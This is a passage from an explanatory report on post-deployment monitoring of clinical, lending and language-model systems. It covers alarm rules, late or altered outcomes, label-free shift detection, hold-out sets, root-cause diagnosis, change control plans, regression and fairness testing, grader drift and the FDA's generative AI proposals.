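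If evaluators found a group by searching for errors, they can monitor it in the same way once an expert has confirmed what its members share. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes how a manufacturer can work out whether a new patient belongs to such a group.

### Writing the alarm rule into the approval

The domain authority should approve the alarm rule together with the acceptance threshold. For the clinic's tool, with four monitored groups, the rule might be:

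| Item | What the approval specifies |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of people with the disease whom the tool misses, overall and in each of the four groups |
| Limit | 15%, because the approved minimum sensitivity is 85% |
| Labels | Biopsy results, plus a random sample of unflagged people in each group, weighted by their chance of selection |
| Warning | A CUSUM chart for rates of 10% and 20% with a height of 3, overall and for each group |
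| Alarm | The lower bound on the miss rate exceeds 15% |
| False alarms | At most a 5% chance for the tests that start in any one year, divided equally among the five measures |
| Restarts | A new test starts every January and runs for two years |
| Yearly check | An ordinary 95% interval for sensitivity, calculated once from the year's cases |
| Changes | Only the domain authority may change the limit, the height or the groups |

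A warning means that the tool may be getting worse, and it comes quickly enough to limit the harm. An alarm is strong evidence that the tool no longer meets the approved minimum. Each of the five measures has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the gambler has to reach £100 to trigger the alarm. At a miss rate of 25%, that takes about 150 cases, which is less than four months for the whole clinic but 18 months for a group with 100 cases a year. Each test therefore runs for two years. For a group with so few cases, the clinic will usually have to act on the warning.

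The yearly check is necessary because the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the tool still meets its minimum. Before approval, the supplier had to prove that sensitivity was at least 85%. The alarm reverses that burden of proof, because the tool is treated as good enough until there is evidence otherwise. A group with very few labelled cases could therefore go for years without an alarm, however badly the tool performed for it. In the yearly check, that group's result would be "not shown", and the authority would have to decide whether to keep using the tool for those patients.

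## What can be tested when outcomes are late, missing or altered by the system?

Monitors that compare performance with a threshold need true outcomes, which may arrive too late to be useful, exist for only some people, or change because someone acted on the system's output.

### Three problems with outcomes

Some outcomes come late. Besides loan defaults, Leest and colleagues mention fraud, which a bank may confirm only after an investigation or a disputed card payment. This delay adds to the time a monitor takes to detect a change. The clinic's CUSUM chart took about five weeks to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%. If each result arrived a year late, the alarm would come after 57 weeks, and the tool would have missed about 57 more people by then.

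Other outcomes never arrive. A lender can't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the medical version, verification bias, in which a test result affects who gets the definitive examination. In the earlier screening example, the tool flagged 438 of the 500 people with the disease. If doctors biopsied only flagged people, the 62 missed cases would not appear in the records and the measured sensitivity would be 100%, even if the tool had found only 50 people. The gaps can also be worse for some groups. A lender that refuses most applicants from one district has few outcomes with which to check its model there.

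The third problem is that a useful warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients a year would have a dangerous drop in blood pressure without extra treatment. The model always flags 200 patients each year. A "true warning" is a flag for one of the 100 at-risk patients.

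| | True warnings | Drops prevented | Drops among flagged patients | Drops among the rest | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent test, nobody sees the warnings | 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| Year 1, doctors respond | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 20% |
| Year 2, better model and faster response | 90 | 72 | 18 | 10 | 64% | 9% |

By year 2, the model's true sensitivity has risen from 80% to 90%, and 28 patients have a dangerous drop instead of 100. But a monitor that compares warnings with recorded outcomes would show sensitivity falling to 64%, below an 85% minimum.

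In simulations reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), the model never changed. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value, and measured positive predictive value was about 65% below its true value.

A hospital that believed these figures might abandon a good model or retrain it on the new records. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, explain why retraining can make things worse. QRISK3 predicts a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, and doctors may prescribe statins to people with high scores. If the drugs work, a model trained on the resulting records would predict a low risk for such people, and doctors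 might stop treating them.

Harm can also go unnoticed because a model's measured performance stays good, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* points out. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that certain patients will die even with intensive care, so doctors don't offer it. The patients then die, and the predictions look correct in the records.

### Why every method without labels needs an assumption

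When outcomes are late or missing, evaluators still have the inputs and the model's outputs. Several methods try to estimate performance from these alone, but the same inputs can be consistent with very different levels of performance.

Suppose a simple tool flags everyone with a cough. In the original test of 1,000 people, 200 had a cough. A year later, 400 in 1,000 do. The table shows three possible explanations.

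| | Coughing | Ill and flagged | Ill and missed | Positive predictive value | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 200 | 80 | 20 | 40% | 14% |
| More people with coughs choose this clinic | 400 | 160 | 15 | 40% | 25.5% |
| The disease has become more common | 400 | 320 | 80 | 80% | 16% |
| A harmless new infection also causes coughs | 400 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 34% |

In each of the last three rows, the clinic sees 400 people with a cough and 600 without. Recording a million more visitors would give a more precise estimate of the share with a cough, but would not show which explanation is true.

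Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without knowing something about the model, evaluators can work out its accuracy on unlabelled data only if their assumptions about the shift determine how likely each outcome is for each input. Assuming either covariate shift or prevalence shift is enough, but the two assumptions give different answers for the same data, as in the second and third rows, so no method can be right in both cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about thresholds that depend on how scores are distributed within each true class.

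Any method that works without outcome labels relies on an assumption about what has changed. Evaluators who use such a method need evidence for that assumption from outside the data, such as a laboratory report that a new virus is circulating.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many models give a probability with each answer. If a model assigns a probability of 90% to 600 answers and 70% to another 400, its average confidence is 82%, which evaluators could use to estimate its accuracy. This works only if the model is well calibrated on the new data. Garg and colleagues note that neural networks calibrated on one population are rarely calibrated on another.

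Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a model's error rate on unlabelled cases without assuming that its probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of 1,000 labelled cases. Evaluators find the confidence level that exactly 100 of the 1,000 cases fall below, say 70%. If 18% of next month's cases fall below 70%, they estimate an error rate of 18%. In the paper's tests on standard image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

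The method assumes that the share of cases below the cut-off will keep matching the share of errors. That assumption fails if the model makes more errors without becoming less confident. In the earlier lending example, defaults reached 10% while the model still predicted 5%. If the lender treats each approved loan as a prediction of repayment, accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, but the model's confidence stayed at 95%, so any estimate based on that confidence would show no change.

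Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for many acceptance thresholds. If 5% of people have a disease, a tool that flags nobody is 95% accurate, but its sensitivity is zero. An accuracy estimate therefore can't show whether the tool still meets a minimum sensitivity.

### Watching for disagreement between models

Another approach is to look for cases where the training data do not determine the answer. Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. If these models also agree on new cases, the training data probably determine the answers, but if they disagree much more than before, the deployed model's answers may be guesses.

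Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan used this idea in Detectron (2023), which trains alternative models to agree with the deployed model on the original data and disagree with it on new cases. This requires keeping the training data, which may include private records, and training more models after deployment. Nguyen and colleagues designed a successor, D3M, that needs neither. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The last layer of a neural network learns a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The average prediction serves as the deployed model, and random draws from the range act as alternative models.
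2. **Calibrate.** The method takes a random batch of held-out cases from the original population, without their labels. For each alternative model, it calculates the share of cases on which that model disagrees with the deployed one, and records the highest share. It repeats this for many batches to learn what is normal.
3. **Deploy.** The method does the same with a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement is above, for example, 90% of the values recorded in the second stage.

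Nguyen and colleagues proved guarantees for an idealised version with two possible outcomes. If the shift is harmless, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen rate plus an amount that shrinks quickly as the training set grows. If the shift is harmful and the alternative models can disagree more on the new cases than on the old ones, the method will probably detect it given enough cases. If the shift is harmful but the models cannot disagree more on the new cases, the method may detect it hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however many cases are tested. This failure is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

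The proofs assume that the relation between input and outcome has not changed, so they don't cover the recession or the harmless new infection. They also don't establish that extra disagreement means lower accuracy. For that, the paper requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the size of the shift, measured as the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. But disagreement cannot rise by more than the size of the shift, so no shift can meet this condition. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, because the deployed model may be right where the alternatives disagree with it.

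The researchers tested D3M on three public datasets in which models were known to do worse on the new data: heart disease records from different hospitals, everyday photographs collected again in a repeat of an earlier effort, and tissue slides that hospitals had stained and scanned differently. The table shows how often each method detected the change, with a target false alarm rate of 10%.

| Method and number of new cases | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
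|---|---|---|---|
| D3M, 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| Detectron, 10 | 24% | 37% | 97% |
| D3M, 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, 50 | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier for old and new data, 50 | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Test on the model's outputs, 50 | 46% | 12% | 87% |

D3M did well with very few cases, but Detectron detected more changes in most comparisons. D3M's results for heart disease also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. D3M's main advantage is that it is easier to run.

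In a fourth test, models used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected it. The first result matters more for a hospital, because fewer alarms about harmless changes leave staff with less to investigate. But D3M doesn't estimate how far performance has fallen, so an alarm doesn't show that a model has dropped below its acceptance threshold.

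### Monitoring harmful shift continuously without labels

D3M tests one batch at a time. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's continuous alarm rule, which compares a model's errors in use with its errors in the original test. A second model is trained to predict the first model's error on each case. These predictions are often poor, so the method uses them only to identify cases with a large error.

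Suppose the deployed model makes a large error on 10% of labelled cases. The second model selects 9% of the labelled cases. Those with a large error make up 7.5% of all labelled cases, and those selected wrongly make up 1.5%. In use, the second model selects 20% of cases. If wrong selections still make up at most 1.5% of all cases, at least 18.5% now have a large error, well above the original 10%. A confidence sequence accounts for chance variation.

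The method assumes that wrong selections never become more common than they were originally. If that holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within a chosen limit. If a lender attracts customers who look unusual but whom its model handles well, the assumption fails and the monitor may raise a false alarm.

Amoukou and colleagues simulated thousands of shifts in four collections of tabular data. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. They then trained models on 2014 US census data from one state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and applied them to other states and later years. Here their method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Some of the missed shifts may have been trivial, because Amoukou and colleagues counted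 any increase in error as harmful. Even so, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model still works.

Evaluators can test all these methods once late outcomes arrive. A lender could store each month's estimate and compare it with actual defaults a year later. If last year's estimates were wrong, the lender should not rely on this year's. Even if they were right, the method could still fail in the next recession.

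### Random audits and second readers

Zhang and colleagues describe the assumptions behind methods that use no labels as difficult to validate. A small random sample of true outcomes can replace such assumptions. Their monitor uses such a sample, so its limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift.

If outcomes are missing because of the system's decisions, the sample has to include people whose outcomes would otherwise stay unknown. A lender could approve a random 200 of the applicants its model would refuse. If 60 of them defaulted, the default rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 37%. Defaults cost the lender money and can damage borrowers' finances. The lender could limit the experiment to applicants just below the cut-off, but would then learn nothing about those with the worst scores.

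Taking biopsies from random healthy people is harder to justify, so a clinic could ask a second reader to examine a random sample of unflagged scans without seeing the tool's output. This also gives a label within days, while the true outcome may take two years to appear. But readers miss cancers too, and in the MASAI trial, standard screening by two radiologists found only 74% of them. If a clinic used such readings as labels, it would count many people with missed cancers as healthy, and the tool's sensitivity could look too high.

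Neither remedy solves the problem of prevented outcomes. An auditor who examines a treated patient's records still sees only what happened after treatment.

### Withholding some warnings

A hospital can learn what would have happened without the warnings by hiding them for a random group of patients, called a hold-out set. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model. The model still scores them in the background, so evaluators can compare its predictions with outcomes it did not influence. They can also use these patients' records to retrain the model safely.

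In the invented blood pressure example, the model's true sensitivity is 90% by year 2. Showing that it is at least 85% would take about 363 patients who have a dangerous drop, as in the earlier sample size table. Without the warnings, one patient in ten would have a drop, so the hospital would have to hide the warnings for about 3,630 patients. Doctors who saw the warnings would have prevented about 261 of those drops.

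Ansari and colleagues compare keeping a hold-out set, a group of patients whose care the model does not influence, to a perpetual randomised trial. They say the ethical concern grows once doctors rely on the model as part of standard care. Chislett and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, since a doctor should normally use any available information that could help a patient, but they argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary for updating such models. Without records free of the model's influence, an update can make its predictions worse for every later patient.

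The strength of that argument depends on how much harm a missed warning can cause. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) suggests that a hold-out set may be acceptable for conditions such as tooth decay, which are not life-threatening and which existing practice often identifies well. If a missed warning can kill, it is very hard to justify 261 preventable emergencies for the sake of one measurement.

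Several designs reduce the objection, although each has a cost:

| Design | How it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choose patients at random | No group bears more than its share of the risk | Patients have usually not consented |
| Choose whole hospitals or regions at random | Doctors in each place can use everything available to them | Care depends on where a patient lives, and the places may not be typical |
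| Ask for volunteers | Patients agree to go without the score | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the results may not apply to everyone |
| Randomise, but favour the recommended treatment | Most patients get the care the model suggests | Evaluators learn less from each patient |
| Introduce the model at sites in random order | No site loses warnings it already had | The comparison ends when the last site joins |

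Chislett and colleagues argue that withholding scores from volunteers may be unjustifiable, even with their consent, if it exposes them to serious harm. Relying on volunteers can also leave some groups out, and the retrained model may then do worse for those groups.

The fourth design, from Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, randomises which high-risk patients get an intervention. They simulated a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, where doctors can respond by scheduling a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. If each high-risk patient has a 90% chance of getting an appointment, evaluators can count each high-risk patient without one as ten people to estimate what would have happened if nobody had been offered an appointment. In the simulations, randomising sped up detection of changes in risk among patients who got an appointment, but slowed detection of changes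 among those who did not.

### Correcting for the effect of treatment

A hospital that can't withhold warnings could monitor its model using only the patients whom doctors left untreated. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can work if evaluators compare patients with the same predicted risk. Sensitivity across all untreated patients would be misleading, because doctors have treated most of those at high risk.

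The comparison is valid if, among patients with the same prediction and other recorded traits, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. It is also valid if doctors act on unrecorded signs, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. Growing trust in a model can make this approach less reliable. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left few untreated patients in that group. When the risk changed most for that group, the alarm came much later.

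Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many outcomes the treatment prevented and add them back:

sensitivity = 1 − (share of all patients who were unflagged and had the outcome) ÷ (observed outcome rate + share of all patients whose outcome the model prevented)

In year 2 of the blood pressure example, 2.8% of patients had a dangerous drop and the model prevented drops in another 7.2%, so 10% would have had one without the model. Patients who had a drop without being flagged made up 1% of all patients, so sensitivity was 1 − (1% ÷ 10%), or 90%, which is the true value. In the researchers' simulations, corrected sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value closely followed their true values.

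The result depends on the estimate of how much treatment prevented. If evaluators thought that the model had prevented drops in 3.6% of patients instead of 7.2%, they would calculate a sensitivity of about 84% and conclude that the model had failed its 85% minimum. Such an underestimate could easily happen, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, who often do badly anyway, so treatment can look less effective than it is. The method corrects for this only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which no test can confirm. It also assumes that the model affects care only through its warnings, and it covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

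Evaluators can do some of this work before the model goes live. If the hospital runs the model for a few months without showing doctors its warnings, it can collect outcomes that the warnings haven't altered, and patients still get the care they already had. Ansari and colleagues note that evaluators can also estimate the treatment's effect then, since that effect doesn't depend on the model and often stays stable over time. Once doctors start acting on the warnings, the hospital will need that estimate to judge whether an apparent decline in the model's performance is real.

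## What should follow an alarm or a model update?

An alarm shows that a system has probably got worse, but not why, and the wrong repair can do damage. For example, a hospital that retrains its model while a laboratory feed is broken may teach the model to expect broken data. Before looking for the cause, staff should decide whether the tool is safe to use in the meantime. If a missed case could be fatal, a second reader or the old procedure should take over that day.

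### Finding the cause

Staff should check the data pipeline first, because a fault there can look like any other kind of change and is often the easiest to confirm. They should also check the labels, since a new definition of the disease can lower measured sensitivity even when the tool works as before, and then check whether the mix of cases has changed. Any drop in performance that remains unexplained may come from a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

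Suppose a clinic's tool must find at least 85% of people with a disease, and it found 90% in its approval test. Over the past year it has found only 390 of 500, or 78%. Staff discover that a failed link left out some patients' blood results. When they recover the results and rerun the tool on the same people, it finds 415, or 83%.

The patients are also older than before. In the approval test, 20% of people with the disease were 65 or over, and now 40% are. With the data repaired, the tool finds 267 of the 300 younger people with the disease (89%) and 148 of the 200 older ones (74%). If the mix of ages were the same as in the approval test, it would find 86% of all people with the disease (0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 74%).

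| Cases | Sensitivity | Part of the fall explained |
|---|---|---|
| This year's, as the tool received them | 78% | |
| This year's, with blood results restored | 83% | 5 points from the data fault |
| The same, reweighted to the original ages | 86% | 3 points from the case mix |
| Approval test | 90% | 4 points from changes within age groups |

The clinic should repair the link at once, but that only brings sensitivity to 83%, which is still too low.

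The split between the last two causes depends on the order of the calculation. In the approval test, the tool found 92.5% of younger people and 80% of older ones. Applying those rates to the new mix gives 87.5%, which attributes 2.5 points to the mix and 4.5 to changes within age groups. Staff should choose the order in advance or report both versions.

The remaining four points are also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 7.6 points if the approval test included 1,000 people with the disease. The disease may look different now, but the older group may also include more people over 80 than before, which two age bands can't show. An expert should read a sample of the newly missed cases before anyone concludes that the relation has changed.

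### Diagnosing a fall before outcomes arrive

This calculation needs true outcomes. In their October 2026 work on counterfactual model testing, Leest and colleagues estimate the effect of each cause without waiting for them. Their method uses old cases with known outcomes and makes them resemble the current ones:

1. Engineers record what happens in the pipeline, such as whether two tables joined correctly, how old the data are and which software version calculated each value.
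2. They reproduce any fault in the old cases. If age is missing for 60% of current customers, they delete it for 60% of the old ones and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. They reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only data that the fault has not affected.
4. They run the model on these altered cases and compare its outputs with the known outcomes, which gives an estimate of current performance.
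5. They repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference is the estimated gain from that repair.

The researchers tested the method on 12 public datasets with differences between populations, such as regions, and on three with changes over time. They added simulated faults so that they knew the right answer. The table shows results for the music streaming service's cancellation model.

| Average error in the estimated F1 score, in hundredths | Missing data | Outdated data | Changed calculations |
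|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changed | 11.2 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| Reweight using all the data | 9.9 | 17.0 | 10.2 |
| Match to old records | 15.7 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Reproduce only the population change | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Reproduce only the fault | 10.2 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| Reproduce both | 6.8 | 8.5 | 7.6 |

Reproducing both changes gave the best estimate in most of the comparisons, but for loan defaults with missing data, assuming nothing had changed gave a slightly better F1 estimate. An average error of 0.07 or 0.08 is also too large to show whether a model is just above or just below its minimum. On the 12 public datasets, the error was about 0.03.

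The method looks more useful for deciding what to repair first. Accounting for the population change made the estimated gain from a repair more accurate in every comparison across the types of fault. Leest and colleagues also followed the streaming model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults, while true outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the link to customers' profiles was failing for many people, but repairing it would have gained little, and a smaller-looking fault in the payment data mattered most. In week 9, correcting the currency units was the best repair, but in a test that ignored the population change, it appeared to make the model slightly worse.

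In week 12, updating the stale activity data would have lowered the F1 score, because sensitivity would have fallen by more than positive predictive value rose. A hospital with a minimum for sensitivity would therefore want to know how a repair would affect it before making the repair. It might still have to repair the data, but it could reset the operating point at the same time.

The method missed a sharp fall in week 8, when cancellations nearly doubled. Nobody established the cause, but reweighting can't reproduce a change in how people with the same recorded traits behave. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault. With four faults at once, the estimates got worse as engineers identified fewer of them. The method has not yet been tested on real incidents in a working system.

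### Matching the response to the cause

A repair that returns a system to its approved state needs no new approval, but a change that puts the system in an untested state does, unless the domain authority approved that kind of change in advance.

| Finding | Response | Fresh approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | Repair the feed and rerun affected cases | No, but report the fault |
| Cut-off no longer suits the cases | Reset the operating point | Yes, unless the approval allows a range |
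| Scores rank people correctly but give the wrong risk | Recalibrate | Yes, or under an approved plan |
| Inputs have a new relation to outcomes | Retrain on new cases | Yes, with a full test, or under an approved plan |
| Failure confined to one group, site or machine | Exclude it until the supplier has a remedy | Yes for a lasting exclusion, but staff can stop at once |
| Serious failure with no known cause | Suspend use | Not to stop, but to restart |

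Teams may be tempted to reset the operating point because it is quick, even when it is the wrong remedy. With its data repaired, the clinic's tool finds 415 of 500 people with the disease. Suppose a lower cut-off would find 20 more, raising sensitivity from 83% to 87%, but would also flag 475 more healthy people. The tool would meet its minimum sensitivity again, but with about 24 more false alarms for each extra case found. If a miss is only nine times as bad as a false alarm, the new cut-off would do more harm than good.

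Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities but keeps their ranking. In the earlier lending example, 10% of applicants with a predicted risk of 5% defaulted. Their odds of default were 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 19, so the lender could multiply everyone's odds by 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1. This would raise an applicant's predicted risk from 20% to about 35%. If the lender refuses anyone above 30%, it would now refuse this applicant without changing its cut-off. Recalibration can therefore change who bears the errors, and in Davis and colleagues' surgical models it did not reliably close gaps between groups.

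Retraining is the natural response when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed permanently. It takes longer, because the supplier needs enough new labels and the old test results don't apply to the retrained model. It can also fit the model too closely to temporary conditions. For example, a lender that retrains on data from a year of recession will overestimate risk after the recovery.

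Before excluding a group or suspending the tool, the clinic should compare the degraded tool with the available alternative, which may be a long waiting list. US federal agencies have less discretion, because they must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply with the required safeguards.

Repairing the system leaves its earlier wrong decisions in place. After a data fault, a benefits agency should find every decision made while the fault was active, rerun those cases with correct data, and reopen those where the result changes. The agency can do this only if it has kept the inputs, the output and the model version for each decision.

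### Approving changes in advance

If a manufacturer had to ask the FDA's permission for every routine update, it might leave a known weakness in place for months. To address this, the agency reviews a predetermined change control plan as part of the original application. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The 2024 version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, divides a plan into three parts, illustrated here with invented examples.

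| Part | What it contains | Example for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer plans | Retrain once a year on new scans from the two approved machines |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release each change | Test on 400 new people with the disease, require at least 85% sensitivity in each group, and keep the old version ready |
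| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | Retraining could help common groups and harm rare ones, so no group may get worse |

The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan, such as adding a third machine, is subject to the usual rules for modifications. The guidance is non-binding. How well a plan protects patients depends on how strict its tests are, because the FDA does not review each updated version before release.

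As with non-inferiority margins, small accepted losses can add up. Suppose a plan allows each update to find up to two percentage points fewer cases than the previous version. If a tool starts out finding 92% of cases and loses 1.5 points with each update, every update passes, but after five the tool finds only 84.5%. If the two-point limit were measured from the original version instead, the second update would fail because it is three points down. With only a floor of 85%, no update would fail until the fifth.

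Performance can also erode in one group while the overall average stays the same. Suppose group A has four fifths of the cases, group B has the rest, and a tool finds 90% of the cases in each. Each update raises the detection rate by one percentage point in group A and lowers it by four in group B, so the overall rate stays at 90%. After five updates, the tool finds 95% of cases in group A and 70% in group B.

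A sound plan compares each update, in every group, with both the fixed minimum and the best version approved so far. It should also limit how many updates the manufacturer can make before the authority reviews the tool again. Some small losses in performance are worth accepting, for example if an update makes the tool work on a new machine, but the authority should limit the total loss across all updates rather than set a new limit for each one.

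### When a supplier changes a language model

Language models now summarise medical records, assess job applications and draft replies to benefit claims. The organisation responsible for these decisions often rents the model from another company, which can change it. The instructions sent with every request, the documents the system searches and the filters on its answers can change too. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists all of these as ways a medical device that uses generative AI can change.

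The first defence is version pinning, where the supplier keeps serving one named version until the customer agrees to move. Innolitics, which sells engineering and regulatory services to medical device makers, advises them in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) to negotiate pinning and notice of changes. Pinning gives customers time for testing, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and a pinned model keeps its faults and outdated medical knowledge.

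The customer can use that time to run a fixed regression set, a collection of cases with agreed answers that it runs through every version. Suppose the old version gets 450 of 500 cases right and the new one 430. If evaluators compare the two percentages as if they came from different cases, a difference this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. But both versions answered the same cases, so evaluators can look only at those where the result changed:

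| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 410 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 30 |

If the versions were equally good, the 60 changed cases should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the paired comparison gives stronger evidence from the same data.

The 40 new errors would matter even if the new version had also corrected 40 old ones, because the new errors might all concern children or drug doses. Evaluators should read them before approving the update. They should also run the old version twice, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the two runs differ on 25 cases, many of the 60 changes may be random.

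A regression set becomes less useful with age because its cases can become unrepresentative and, if they are public, the next model may have been trained on the answers. Innolitics reports that the FDA raises both concerns about public benchmarks. Evaluators should keep the set private and add recent cases each year, but keep a fixed core of cases so they can compare model versions.

Innolitics proposed in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. This takes little work if a computer can check the answers, but the alarm rule must account for repeated testing. A nightly test on old cases also can't show how the model performs on new kinds of patient.

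### Paired tests for names and dialect

With open-ended text, evaluators can test for unequal treatment by changing only one feature of a case. Suppose an employer's model recommends which applicants to interview. Evaluators submit each of 400 real applications twice, once under a name common in one ethnic group and once under a name common in another. The model recommends 36 applicants only under the first group's name and 12 only under the second's, a net difference of 24, or six percentage points. If names made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

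The method ensures that the two sets of applicants are equally qualified, which is hardly ever true of real groups. But a name can also suggest age or social class, so evaluators should use many names for each group. They should also submit some applications twice under the same name to see how often the answer changes at random.

Dialect is harder to vary because rewriting a benefits claim in a regional dialect can add or remove information, so a speaker of the dialect should check that both versions mean the same. Comparing the model's answers to the two versions can then show whether it treats the writers differently, but not which answer is right. If one patient is advised to go to hospital and the other to rest, a clinician has to decide which advice was wrong. Some differences are correct, because a patient's age or sex can change the likely diagnosis.

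### When the grader drifts

Free-text answers have no simple right or wrong label, so somebody has to grade them. Organisations increasingly use a second language model for this, and that model can change too.

Suppose a medical assistant gives 2,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe. The assistant stays the same, but the supplier updates the grader.

| | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | Apparent unsafe rate |
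|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 90 of 100 | 38 of 1,900 | 6.4% |
| New grader | 60 of 100 | 19 of 1,900 | 4.0% |

The assistant seems to have become much safer, although the real rate is 5% throughout. To catch this, evaluators keep a set of answers that experts have already graded, and have the grader score it again after every update. They can also use the results to correct the apparent rate:

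true unsafe rate = (apparent rate − share of safe answers flagged) ÷ (share of unsafe answers flagged − share of safe answers flagged)

For the new grader, this gives (3.95% − 1%) ÷ (60% − 1%) = 5%. The expert-graded set limits how accurate the correction can be. If that set contains 50 unsafe answers and the grader flags 45 of them, the 95% interval for the grader's true detection rate still runs from 79% to 96%.

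Innolitics has proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the grader and accept more than 95% of its judgements, with a second model also checking them. A single agreement rate is too weak a test, just as overall accuracy is for a rare disease. If fewer than 5% of answers were unsafe, a grader that passed every answer would meet the threshold. Evaluators should measure agreement separately for safe and unsafe answers, and for each relevant dialect and patient group. The second model can't replace the experts because it may miss the same errors as the first.

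Human grading also drifts as graders tire, leave or get used to the model's style. Evaluators can measure this drift by mixing some previously graded answers into the graders' work without telling them which ones. If two experts disagree about an answer, the grading instructions may be at fault.

### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The agency's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

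The paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA would then test the device somewhat as the medical profession tests doctors, with an examination followed by supervised practice. Innolitics describes ten elements of the examination, which a manufacturer would select according to the device's use and risk:

| Area | What the tests would cover |
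|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, expressing uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations, communication |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers when the wording changes, performance across subgroups, including dialects and literacy levels |
| Acting on its own | Planning safely, noticing errors in its tools, stopping for human approval |

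The manufacturer would set the acceptance criteria in advance and test the finished device, not just the underlying language model. The graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer.

The second stage could range from a test on past patients or a silent test in a working clinic to a prospective trial. When there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel's consensus or with a median clinician. These standards are very different, because about half of clinicians do better than the median. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

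After a device is sold, its manufacturer could repeat the examination periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and monitor for drift. Arnold & Porter describes a range of options for handling updates, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the update. The FDA also suggests a voluntary file through which a model's developer could confidentially give the agency information for use in device applications. Innolitics says the file could include commitments to give notice of updates, but the FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose information.

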